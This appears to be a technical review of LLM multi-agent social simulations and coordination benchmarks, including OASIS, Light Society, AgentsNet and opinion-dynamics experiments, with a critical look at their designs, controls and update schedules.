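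### Cautious advice and copied votes

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. Yang and colleagues tested for it among 196 agents modelled on real users with large followings. The agents discussed Helen, a successful writer of westerns who is thinking of writing a more ambitious novel that might fail. The prompts gave every agent a "conservative" starting view, meaning that Helen should avoid the risk. Every ten steps, for 80 steps, the researchers asked each agent for its advice, and GPT-4o-mini compared the answer with the agent's first one.

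The advice became more cautious as the discussion went on. The shift was larger with a version of Llama that had its safety training removed, which often used sweeping phrases such as "always better". But the researchers report no control group of agents that answered the same questions without talking to anyone. Discussion may have caused the shift, or the model may exaggerate a view that its prompt repeatedly assigns to it. The second explanation is plausible because *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) identifies how researchers construct personas as a driver of polarization in such simulations.

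In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues added 10,000 and then 100,000 generated users and asked the same 196 agents for advice. The answers became more varied, and the judging model rated them more helpful. The paper presents these results under the question of whether more agents make a simulation more accurate, but Yang and colleagues did not compare the answers with those of people, so the results don't show whether accuracy improved.

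The herding experiment does include a human comparison. In a 2013 study, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave online comments a random first vote and watched how later readers voted. Yang and colleagues imitated this with 3,600 agents and 116,932 real Reddit comments. Some comments started with one like, some with one dislike, and the rest with neither. The agents could see the scores but couldn't follow or mute anyone.

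Comments that started with a like ended up with scores close to those in the human study, but comments that started with a dislike scored clearly lower among agents than among people. Human readers tended to raise the scores of these comments again, while the agents added dislikes or withheld likes. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow the herd more readily than humans, who judge more critically.

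Part of the gap may be due to how few agents read each post. With 3,600 agents, an activation probability of 0.1 and 40 steps, the run had about 14,400 activations, and an active agent read one post from its feed. The researchers published 200 posts per step, or 8,000 in total, so each post had fewer than two readings on average. If the final score includes the planted vote, many disliked comments would have stayed at −1 because nobody else voted on them. Counting only the later votes would distinguish copying from a lack of votes. The agents also read comments from March 2023, so they judged different material from the people in the older study.

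A second herding experiment used posts containing false statements, such as that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta. GPT-4o rated how strongly each comment disagreed with the post. With 100 agents, starting a post with a like, a dislike or neither made no difference to the ratings. With 10,000, agents disagreed more with posts that started with a dislike. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a herd effect that is stronger in larger groups.

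The effect may have appeared only in the large run because that run produced more data, not because each post had a larger audience. Active agents read five posts at a time, so over 30 steps the small run had 100 × 0.1 × 30 × 5 = 1,500 readings of 219 posts, and the large run had 150,000 readings of 21,919 posts. Each post was therefore read about seven times in both runs. The small run produced only 14 comments per step across all three groups, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Repeating the small run a hundred times and pooling the results would show whether the effect was present there too.

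### A million agents, most of them idle

For the largest run, Yang and colleagues generated users by drawing ages, professions and personality types at random and having a language model write the biographies. Each generated user could follow prominent accounts that matched its interests. The resulting network has large hubs, while ordinary users start with few or no followers, so their reposts can reach others mainly through the recommender. Celebrity accounts then posted four pairs of news items, each pair consisting of a true and a false version.

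Celebrities had an activation probability of 0.1 per time step, and ordinary agents 0.01. In a run of 60 steps, an ordinary agent would be expected to act 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 times, and the chance that it never acts would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

| Times an ordinary agent acts in 60 steps | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Never | 54.7% |
| Once | 33.2% |
| Twice | 9.9% |
| Three times or more | 2.2% |

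The program doesn't call the model for an inactive agent, so that agent reads nothing. About 450,000 agents would take part in a run of that length, and most of them would look at the platform only once. An agent that acts once can pass on a rumour, but it can't change its mind later, answer a reply, or see that the people it follows have stopped discussing it.

In all four pairs, more posts discussed the false item than the true one. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents prefer novel and emotionally provocative posts, as earlier research had found for people on Twitter. Four pairs are too few to establish this. If false items had no advantage, they would still draw more posts in all four pairs one time in 16. Using a million agents doesn't make that coincidence less likely, because they all react to the same eight texts.

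The true and false texts also differ in tone and format. In one pair, the true item is that Amazon is expanding drone delivery, and the false one is that it will get rid of all its delivery drivers within two years. The false version is more alarming and would probably spread better even if it were true. All four false items carry hashtags, such as #EducationCrisis, and none of the true ones do. The "true" entertainment item reports record earnings for *Avengers: Forever*, a film that doesn't exist. A count of posts about a rumour can also include posts that dispute it. A fair test would need many pairs matched in tone and format, including dull false items and shocking true ones.

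### What later studies have checked

Since 2024, researchers have often used OASIS for purposes that don't test its account of how news spreads. *Shachi* (2025) rebuilt an X-like scenario with GPT-4o-mini, but used only one influential agent, 110 followers and ten rounds. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) runs on OASIS but prevents agents from writing new posts, because it focuses more on how they react to what they see than on the network.

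Comparisons between other simulators and real data have had mixed results. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) followed three real online events over seven time steps, and the simulated attitudes became slightly more biased and less varied than the real ones. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) used only three hateful cascades and one harmless one of similar size from the platform Bluesky, so even a close match could be due to chance.

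Many studies make no such comparison. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in which researchers rely on human raters who find the output plausible or on overall statistics that give little information about individual users. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) calls for standard benchmarks of realism before anyone uses such simulations to evaluate new platform rules. For OASIS, the obvious next step is to rerun the 198 cascades with a current model and include users who saw each post and ignored it.

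### Light Society: a queue for a billion agents

OASIS calls a model every time an agent acts, which becomes very slow at scale. In the polarization setting with a million agents, a single step of three simulated minutes took 18 hours on 27 high-end graphics processors. Guan and colleagues reached a billion agents with Light Society, which uses a queue of time-stamped events instead of fixed steps and replaces nearly all the model calls with table lookups.

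Event queues process the earliest event first and break ties by priority level. Suppose Ada posts about the bridge at 9:01 and Ben opens his feed at 9:02. In OASIS, both events fall within one step, so Ben won't see the post until his next active step. A queue can process Ada's post first, so that Ben sees it at 9:02. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) also uses an event-driven design for a simulated social platform, with posts arriving from Bluesky in real time and agents whose activity imitates human rhythms.

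The billion-agent run makes almost no use of this precision. It consists of 100 rounds, and all events in a round have the same time stamp, so the program processes them in one batch, which in practice is synchronous updating. In each round, a random 1% of the 200 million influencers contact all their followers. Each influencer therefore contacts its followers once on average during the run, and about 37% never do.

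The billion agents share 10,000 profiles, so about 100,000 agents have the same biography. Guan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash play out about 400,000 encounters per topic and trained a small model to predict its answers. They stored the predictions in a table for every combination of two profiles and two opinions, which gives 10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million entries. Each encounter among the billion agents is one lookup in this table, so followers don't read any messages, and any two with the same profile and opinion react identically to the same influencer.

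Opinions in this run also can't travel further than one link, because influencers speak only to followers and followers never speak. The simulation therefore shows how a billion agents respond to a fixed set of influencers, but it can't show a cascade. In a test with 10,000 agents, the share who agreed with a statement fell and then recovered. Guan and colleagues attribute the recovery partly to pressure from already converted neighbours. If that test followed the same one-way design, those neighbours couldn't have exerted any pressure.

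Five runs of the billion-agent simulation with different random seeds gave nearly identical results, with a relative spread of at most 0.006%. This agreement is little evidence of accuracy, because random differences cancel out in such a large population, while an error in the table affects every run in the same way. On the question of whether AI will cause mass unemployment, the most accurate version of the chosen small model differed from Gemini by 8.6 percentage points in how often agents changed their minds. Guan and colleagues recommend choosing a version partly by how small this gap is, since a model that predicts individual answers slightly better can be much further off on the overall rate of change.

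A smaller experiment made more use of Light Society's queue. Its 1,000 agents could both speak and listen, and a language model handled every update. Guan and colleagues compared six networks over 20 simulated days. Opinions stayed about as widely spread as at the start in the three sparse networks. They moved closer together and became more sceptical in the three dense ones, which included part of a real friendship network from the streaming site Twitch. The Twitch network thus behaved much like artificial networks with the same number of links, even though its members formed far more close-knit circles.

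However, density also changed how many messages each agent heard. The schedule allowed 20 speeches a day, or 400 in total, and each reached all of the speaker's neighbours. With six neighbours on average, as in two of the sparse networks, an agent heard about 2.4 messages over the whole run. With 54 neighbours, it heard about 22. Opinions in the dense networks may have converged because of who was linked to whom, or only because each agent heard nine times as many messages. Running the sparse networks for nine times as long would help to separate these two explanations.

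## AgentsNet: coordination by messages to neighbours only

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests networks of LLM agents on puzzles with checkable solutions, such as choosing exactly one leader. Each agent can write only to its direct neighbours, and none sees the whole network. Checkable solutions make it possible to compare which network helps agents most, which can't be done by comparing opinions in a simulated society because nobody knows how far those ought to converge.

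### The LOCAL model

These rules come from the LOCAL model, which Nathan Linial introduced in 1992 to study networks of computers. The computers work in synchronous rounds. According to *Triangle-Free Coloring in LOCAL via Resilient Lovász Local Lemma* (2026), in each round every computer may do any amount of calculation, draw random numbers, and exchange messages of any length with its neighbours. At the end, each computer outputs its own part of the solution, such as its colour. Algorithms are judged only by the number of rounds they take.

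After *r* rounds, a computer's state can depend only on what lies within *r* links of it. If Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve form a chain in that order, then after two rounds Ada can have information from Ben and Cleo but not from Dan or Eve, however well everyone reasons. Theorists use this limit to prove that some problems need a minimum number of rounds, and those minimums also hold for LLM agents. Proofs that a certain number of rounds is enough are less useful for LLM agents, because they assume computers that follow the right procedure without mistakes.

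### From first message to final answer

At the start, an agent's prompt contains the task, its own name, its neighbours' names, the number of agents and the number of rounds. In each round, the program shows the agent its neighbours' latest messages, and the model replies with a JSON object that has one entry per recipient. Ben might write:

`{"Ada": "I think you should lead.", "Cleo": "Ada should lead. Please tell Dan."}`

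If an agent leaves out a neighbour, that neighbour receives nothing from it in that round. If the reply isn't valid JSON, the program calls the model again with the whole history, including the faulty reply, and a request to retry.

After the last round, the program prompts each agent for a final answer in a fixed format, such as "yes" or "no" to whether it is the leader. The models needed at most one retry to produce a valid answer. Only these final answers count towards the score, so a group that agrees on a leader in its messages still fails if a second agent answers "yes".

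### Five tasks

In the table, Δ is the highest degree in the network.

| Task | Each agent's answer | The group succeeds if | News needed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | One of Δ + 1 groups | No two neighbours are in the same group | Nearby |
| Vertex cover | Coordinator or not | Every link has a coordinator at one end or both, and every coordinator has a neighbour who isn't one | Nearby |
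| Matching | A neighbour's name, or "none" | Partners name each other, and no two neighbours are both left single | Nearby |
| Leader election | Leader or not | Exactly one agent is the leader | The whole network |
| Consensus | 0 or 1 | All answers are the same | The whole network |

Colouring is a local task because an agent has at most Δ neighbours, who can occupy at most Δ groups, so one group is always free whatever happens elsewhere. With only three groups, most networks lack this guarantee, and agents may have to coordinate across the whole network, as Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*.

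Local tasks can still be difficult. If two neighbours both see that group 3 is free and join it in the same round, they clash, and if they reason alike they may both leave it in the next. They need a way to break the tie, such as letting the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet choose first. *Sublogarithmic Distributed Vertex Coloring with Optimal Number of Colors* (2026) recounts a result proved by Linial: even on a ring, colouring with a fixed number of groups takes more rounds as the ring grows. The minimum number of rounds grows extremely slowly, in proportion to log* *n*, the number of times one must take the logarithm of *n* to reach 1 or less. With base 2, log* *n* is 3 for 16 agents and 4 for 100.

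Leader election requires information from the whole network because two agents at opposite ends could both claim to be leader. The argument that consensus also requires this is weaker. In the standard version of consensus, each agent starts with a value and the group must agree on one of these values. Agents in AgentsNet have no starting values, so they could succeed without exchanging any messages if they all happened to answer 0. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) describes a harder game in which agents have preferred colours that may conflict, and earn nothing unless everyone chooses the same colour.

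### How many rounds are enough

For the two global tasks, Grötschla and colleagues allow 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the network's diameter. Any agent's message can reach any other agent within *D* rounds, and a reply can return within another *D*, which leaves one round to spare. For five agents, this gives:

| Network | Diameter | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 |
| Star | 2 | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 |
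| Fully connected | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 |

If the agents had agreed on a plan in advance, *D* rounds would be enough. Each agent in the chain could pass on every name it has heard, so after four rounds all five would know every name, and the first in the alphabet would become leader. But they start without a plan. If Ada proposes this one, her proposal takes four rounds to reach Eve, and carrying it out could take another four. Nine rounds are enough for that, but hardly enough for a second attempt if Eve has meanwhile proposed a different plan.

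For the three local tasks, the number of rounds depends only on the size of the network: four rounds for 4 agents, five for 8 and six for 16.

### Results from 2025

The main test used 27 networks, nine of each size. A third were small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are shortcuts, a third were scale-free networks, which have hubs, and a third were Delaunay networks, which link nearby points on a map. The table shows the share of puzzles each model solved, for six of the ten models. A puzzle counts as solved only if the agents' answers together form a correct solution.

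| Model | Colouring | Vertex cover | Matching | Leader election | Consensus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
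| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

Much stronger models have since replaced all ten, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can do today. Most models did better on the global tasks than on the local ones, although the global tasks require information from more distant agents. A likely reason is that in a global task everyone can adopt one proposal, whereas in a local task neighbours have to make different choices that fit together.

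GPT-4.1 mini is an extreme case, scoring 0.99 on consensus and 0.05 on colouring. On average, only 58% of the links in its colourings joined agents in different groups. Random choices would have averaged at least two thirds, because two neighbours choosing at random pick the same group with probability 1/(Δ + 1), which is at most one third in these networks. Agents running on the same model probably tended to pick the same group, which makes consensus easy but leads to invalid colourings. Running the consensus task without messages would show how much of the high score comes from this tendency.

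Better reasoning seems to help agents break such ties. In *LoopBench* (2025), agents colour rings of 3, 5 and 11 members and are scored on how close they come to a solution. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 55–72%, while the small GPT-4.1 Nano scored close to zero.

Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 81 larger networks of 20 to 100 agents, with 2*D* + 1 rounds for all five tasks. Its success fell steadily with size and was near zero at 100 agents. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which requires every agent to be right. If each agent independently got its part right 95% of the time, a group of 16 would succeed in 44% of runs and a group of 100 in 0.6%. Real errors aren't independent, but a score near zero still doesn't mean that most agents were wrong.

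### What went wrong

The transcripts contain several kinds of failure. In a matching puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, neighbours Kyle and Dorothy told each other in the second round that they were pursuing other partners. Both plans failed, but neither wrote to the other again. At the end both answered "none", each relying on a message several rounds old.

In another group, four fully connected agents running on o4-mini needed three coordinators to cover all the links. Three of the agents had agreed on this. In the last round, the fourth, Jeremy, announced that the network was a star with himself at the centre and that he should be the only coordinator. Two agents believed him, although earlier messages contradicted him. Danielle didn't, and kept to the old plan, in which she was the only agent who wasn't a coordinator. Jeremy ended up as the only coordinator, which left the links among the other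 three uncovered. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, which helps both good plans and mistakes to spread.

Synchronous rounds also caused trouble. In one colouring puzzle, several agents noticed that too many of them had chosen group 2 and moved to group 3 at the same time. Two of them then discussed how confusing it was that their messages kept crossing. If the agents had acted in turn, the second could have seen the first one's move and stayed where it was.

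Agents sometimes had a sound idea but didn't explain it. An agent called Henry told his neighbours that his priority was 42 and asked for theirs, without explaining that he wanted agents to choose groups in order of priority. Another agent, Kyle, worked out what the numbers were for, but the agents never adopted the rule, and some switched groups after announcing their choice.

### Too few rounds, or no shared plan?

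Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. More rounds might have helped them, but would not necessarily help agents who never agree on a strategy or who trust a false message. All these failures receive the same score, so telling them apart requires further experiments.

Rachmut and colleagues kept the number of rounds fixed and varied how much the agents were told about strategy. They ran the AgentsNet code with 16 agents and 2*D* + 1 rounds, and put parts of a known algorithm in the prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, pseudocode descriptions of individual steps, such as how to propose a group, cut the average error score for colouring from 1.99 to 0.34. The score is logarithmic, so this is a fall from about 2.5 clashing links to fewer than one. Ordinary code that followed the algorithm solved every local puzzle in the same number of rounds, so the round limit did not prevent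 the agents from solving them.

In the matching task, however, agents given the full algorithm made more errors than agents given no guidance, perhaps because they had trouble following such detailed instructions. The number of rounds does matter for some methods. On harder versions of the tasks, such as colouring with three groups, Rachmut and colleagues also tried an exhaustive search that is certain to find the best solution if it runs long enough. Even when run as ordinary code, it sometimes did worse than the Gemini agents within the round limit.

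*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) removed nearly all time pressure. Its agents started with numbers between 0 and 50, broadcast to the whole group, and had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. A rule such as "take the lowest" would have needed only one exchange. Yet only 41.6% of 600 runs without malicious agents ended in a valid agreement, and most of the failures ran out of time. Success fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Both models were small, and the larger, Qwen3-14B, did far better than Qwen3-8B (67.4% against 15.8%). Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention malicious agents, and in 59.1% when it warned that there might be some.

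Agents can also stop too soon. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *Silo-Bench*, where each agent holds part of the data for a calculation and submits its answer when it sees fit. In 37% of the runs they analysed, agents submitted before they had heard from enough others. One agent answered after contacting 28 of 100. In 30% the group ended with conflicting answers, and in 29% agents had all the data but miscalculated. (One run can fall into several of these categories.)

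In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) reran the AgentsNet tasks with up to 100 agents and found that only fully connected groups reached consensus consistently. They attribute the failures in sparse networks to clusters of agents that can't merge. But they too allowed 2*D* + 1 rounds, so information had time to travel from every agent to every other. The clusters must have persisted because of what the agents passed on or how they decided. The result is weak evidence that sparse networks prevent agreement in general, because each configuration was run only once and most of the 2025 models reached consensus on sparse networks of up to 16 agents.

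Full connection also used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in that study, because it took fewer rounds. To reach consensus, 100 fully connected agents used about 2.6 million tokens in three rounds, compared with 10.7 million in 15 rounds on a small-world network.

### Passing messages along in 2026

The most recent test of this kind doesn't require agents to devise a strategy, so they can fail only by not carrying out a known procedure. In *CypherMAS*, Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) give each agent an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. Each agent sees the whole network and knows who holds the key to its own message. It has to send the message to that agent through intermediaries and get the decrypted text back, while relaying and decrypting messages for others.

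Distance makes this hard. In a ring of 25 agents, the key is 12 links away, so a request and its answer take 24 relays in total. In a star, most such exchanges take four. If agents lost 2% of messages at each relay, 92% of answers would arrive after a four-relay exchange, but only 62% after a 24-relay one.

Recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, differ widely on this test. When agents wrote freely, all of those running on GLM-5.2 recovered their messages in the star and the ring, and 96% did in a chain. Hardly any agents running on gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model, succeeded on any network. In the ring, 47% of agents succeeded with Qwen3.6-27B and 93% with its successor of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B. Requiring messages to follow a format with set fields did not reliably improve on free text. It helped Gemma4-31B in the ring but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score there to 75%.

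### What a known correct answer adds

The question in the OASIS polarization test had no correct answer, so the researchers used another LLM to judge the agents' advice. With a puzzle that has a known solution, researchers can check the agents' answers without a judge and can also run useful controls. For example, Rachmut and colleagues could compare agents with ordinary code under the same limit on rounds.

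Liu and colleagues compared each team with a single agent that had all the data. On their hardest tasks, a single gpt-oss-120b agent solved 80% of the problems sized for two agents, while a team of two solved 41%, so dividing the work roughly halved the success rate. On problems sized for 50 agents, the team solved none, but the single agent solved only 27%. Much of the failure at that size therefore came from the difficulty of the problems. Without the single-agent comparison, readers might have attributed all of it to poor coordination.

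This kind of score measures how well AI agents work together, but not whether they would spread a rumour or change their minds as people do, because those activities have no correct outcome. Even for AI teams, a success rate doesn't measure wasted model calls. In the chain, with the fixed message format, GLM-5.2 succeeded for 91% of agents but used 1,248 model calls on average, when 624 would have been enough for all of them. Kostromin and colleagues traced most of the excess to repeated messages, which made up 45% of the total.

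## Opinion exchange in rounds and one agent at a time

Suppose Ada wants the town to rebuild its closed bridge and Ben doesn't, and each always adopts the other's last opinion. Under synchronous updating, Ada switches to no while Ben switches to yes, and they keep swapping opinions every round forever. If Ada updates before Ben, she switches to no, Ben sees that she agrees with him, and neither changes opinion again.

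Many simulators fall between synchronous updating and updating one agent at a time. If Ada and Ben each have an activation probability of 0.5, each round has a 50% chance that exactly one of them acts, which brings them into agreement. Otherwise, both act and swap opinions, or neither acts, and they still disagree. They agree after two rounds on average. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, describes a similar scale, in which the program updates a random fraction *f* of the *N* agents at each step. Synchronous updating is *f* = 1, and updating one agent at a time is *f* = 1/*N*.

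The update schedule can also change what agents agree on. Suppose that Ada's opinion is 0, Ben's is 1, and each moves halfway towards the other. If they move at the same time, both reach 0.5 in one round. If Ada moves first, she goes to 0.5, Ben then goes to 0.75, and they converge on 2/3 as they keep alternating. If Ben moves first, they converge on 1/3. Whoever moves first changes opinion more, however long the simulation runs. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) likewise warns that synchronous and asynchronous runs of one model can differ greatly even after a correction for step length.

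### An older dispute about cooperation

Long before LLMs, researchers argued about whether simulated agents should update in rounds or one at a time. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed simple players on a grid and had them play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. After every round, each player copied the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors coexisted in shifting patterns, which suggested that fixed neighbourhoods protect cooperation.

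Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran the game on a 99 × 99 grid with a single defector in the middle. With synchronous updating they got the same patterns. When they updated one player at a time, at the same average rate, all 9,801 players were defecting within about a hundred generations. Huberman and Glance argued that social systems rarely have a global clock, so the patterns might be a product of the program. When players acted one at a time on out-of-date scores, longer delays led to more cooperation.

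Nowak and colleagues replied in 1994 that their essential results still held in continuous time. The timing of updates can therefore determine the outcome in one version of a game but not in every version. The direction of its effect also varies. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations* reports that in the Snowdrift game, a relative of the prisoner's dilemma, a spatial layout helps cooperation only under asynchronous updating and hinders it under synchronous updating.

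### Thirty-two agents with friends and opponents

LLM agents don't follow a fixed copying rule, so these results may not apply to them. In August 2026, researchers published an experiment in which thousands of communities of LLM agents exchanged opinions in synchronous rounds. In a smaller test, the agents acted at random times. Each community had 32 agents running on one of four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama 3.1 8B.

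The agents discussed 40 mathematics competition problems, each with one right and one wrong option, and 20 political statements, such as the claim that stricter gun laws would reduce violent crime. For the political statements, the agents played personas based on real survey respondents. For the mathematics, each agent received a different solved problem as its expertise.

All agents first answer without any messages. In each of the next eight rounds, each agent sends its neighbours two sentences with its current answer and main reason, reads what they sent, and answers again. The program samples this answer five times and takes the majority.

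Links can be friendly or unfriendly. The prompt lists the latest incoming messages under two headings, one for sources the agent tends to agree with and one for sources it tends to disagree with. It also includes the persona and the question, but not earlier messages or the agent's own previous answer. Apart from its persona, the agent therefore has as little reason to keep its last opinion as Ada and Ben had.

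The main results cover 9,600 communities (60 questions × 10 networks × 4 repeats × 4 models). The researchers kept only the questions on which agents' answers varied most when asked repeatedly, because discussion can't change an answer that never varies. Since these models are easy to sway on the selected questions, discussion would probably change fewer answers on a random selection.

### Majorities, right answers and political drift

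A community counted as split if its average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, was within 0.2 of zero. If every agent answers consistently, 19 against 13 is a split and 20 against 12 is a majority. A community that starts split can stay split or converge on a majority, while one that starts with a majority can keep it, lose it or reverse it. Lost and reversed majorities were a minority of cases but not rare, reaching 11–12% with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen.

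Agents also became more consistent over the rounds. At first many gave mixed answers across the five samples, but they later settled on one side. They usually settled on the same side, but sometimes split into opposing groups. The way the questions were selected partly explains the early mixed answers.

On the mathematics questions, communities switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse with all four models, and the gains were strong for all but Llama. The agents may not have learned from one another's expertise, though. The prompt told them to answer on instinct without working anything out, but their messages had to include a reason, so discussion may have helped by prompting some reasoning. A single agent that reread its own reasons for eight rounds would be a useful comparison.

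Llama's communities also drifted towards one of the two answer labels, and the share favouring the other fell from 39% to 16%. Both labels were correct equally often on the mathematics questions, so this drift was unrelated to the content.

For the political questions, the researchers counted how many communities leaned right on 12 statements. Agreeing was the right-leaning answer for six of them and the left-leaning answer for the other six.

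| Model | Leaned right at the start | Leaned right after eight rounds | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | just under 53% | 13% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |

If majorities had simply won over their minorities, the first two columns would be almost the same. Something in the discussion favoured the right-leaning side with three of the models, even GPT-4o-mini, whose communities mostly started on the left. Each row covers 480 communities but only 12 statements, so different statements might produce a different drift.

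### Social pressure as a formula

The researchers model these changes with a formula from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Agent *i* has an opinion *s*ᵢ of +1 or −1. The link *J*ᵢⱼ between two agents is +1 if it is friendly, −1 if it is unfriendly and 0 if there is none. The total pressure in the community is

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢ sᵢ

The pressure falls by 1 when two friends agree and rises by 1 when they disagree. For an unfriendly pair, the effects are reversed. The term *g*ᵢ is the agent's own bias on the question. The researchers estimate it from the text of the persona and the question, so they can calculate it for questions not used to fit the formula.

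Agents tend towards the opinion that lowers the pressure, but not with certainty. The basic formula assumes that an unfriendly neighbour pushes an agent away as strongly as a friendly one pulls it closer. A better version gives the two kinds of link separate weights, and one can write it as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), with x = a × F + b × U + g

Here *F* is the sum of the friendly neighbours' opinions and *U* is the sum of the unfriendly neighbours'. Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2 and Ada's bias is −0.5. If two friendly neighbours and one unfriendly neighbour all say yes, then x = 2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.7, and Ada says yes with about 85% probability.

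The fitted weight of a friendly neighbour ranged from 0.99 to 3.03. The weight of an unfriendly neighbour never exceeded 0.73, but it was positive in six of the eight combinations of model and question type. In most cases, then, telling an agent that it tended to disagree with a source weakened the source's influence but did not reverse it. This helps to explain why agreement was common, since opposing camps can't easily last if their members keep moving towards each other. Neighbours with the right answer to a mathematics problem also had more influence than those with the wrong one.

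*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the bias term. It starts with models in which agents average their neighbours' opinions, and adds an innate opinion to which each agent tends to return. This cut the error in tracking the group's mean opinion by up to 88%. In the 32-agent communities, by contrast, bias without any influence from neighbours predicted hardly better than chance for three of the four models. The two results are compatible, because selecting questions on which agents vary leaves out those on which their bias is strongest.

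### Predicting new questions and networks

The researchers fitted the formula on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a program could score well by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore averaged the accuracy over four cases: agents who switched to yes, switched to no, stayed at yes and stayed at no. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on new questions and new random networks. "Eight rounds" means that the formula predicted all later opinions from the initial ones alone.

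| Prediction method | Politics, next round | Politics, eight rounds | Maths, next round | Maths, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 50.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Own bias only | 48.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| Bias and the community's average opinion | 59.2% | 57.2% | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| Bias and links, one weight | 75.6% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 60.4% |
| Bias and links, separate weights | 86.3% | 77.2% | 85.0% | 65.9% |

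The community's average opinion is a much poorer predictor, so who is linked to whom clearly matters. The formula also worked on network types it had not been fitted to, such as square grids, where it predicted the next round with over 90% accuracy. It was less reliable over eight rounds. On triangular grids, it scored 59.7% for mathematics, compared with 58.8% for the version with one weight.

This limit comes partly from the agents, because identical communities often ended differently when the researchers reran them. The formula was better at predicting how many communities would converge, split or switch sides. Its predicted shares of communities were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, although it overestimated how many individual agents would go back and forth.

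A further test checked whether these results apply only to small models. It mixed 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model from July 2026, with 32 running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The formula predicted the next round about as well as before, with 81.9% for politics and 80.0% for mathematics. Over eight rounds of mathematics, however, the community's average opinion predicted better than the formula (70.9% against 67.4%). This test used one network and one run per question, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

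### Agents that reconsider at random times

For the asynchronous test, the researchers kept the questions, the 32 agents and the random networks, but used only GPT-4o-mini. They divided each of the eight rounds into 1,000 slots and gave every agent a 0.05% chance of acting in each slot. An agent therefore acted four times per run on average, compared with eight with synchronous rounds, and about 2% of agents never acted after their first answer. If two agents were due to act in the same slot, the program put them in random order. When an agent acted, it read the latest message from each neighbour, including any sent earlier in the same round.

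Even when agents acted one at a time, their information was not fully up to date, because each agent wrote its message before it reconsidered. Its neighbours heard of a change of mind only after its next turn, two rounds later on average. This delay can recreate the problem that separate turns are meant to solve. For example, Ada reads Ben's "no", sends him "yes", and only then switches to no. Ben reads her outdated "yes" and adopts it. If they strictly alternate turns, they never settle. If turns are random, Ada may act again before Ben does, in which case she sends him "no" and they agree.

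The researchers then compared prediction methods over eight rounds, again with new questions and new random networks. This table shows plain accuracy, which rewards predicting no change, so its figures can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Prediction method | Politics, all together | Politics, random times | Maths, all together | Maths, random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 71.6% | 76.9% | 57.7% | 65.0% |
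| Separate weights, everyone reconsiders each round | 76.7% | 62.8% | 64.9% | 54.7% |
| Separate weights, only some reconsider each round | 80.3% | 78.5% | 67.8% | 65.9% |

The method in the last row adds one number, *ε*, the chance that an agent reconsiders during a round:

expected next opinion = (1 − ε) × current opinion + ε × expected opinion after reconsidering

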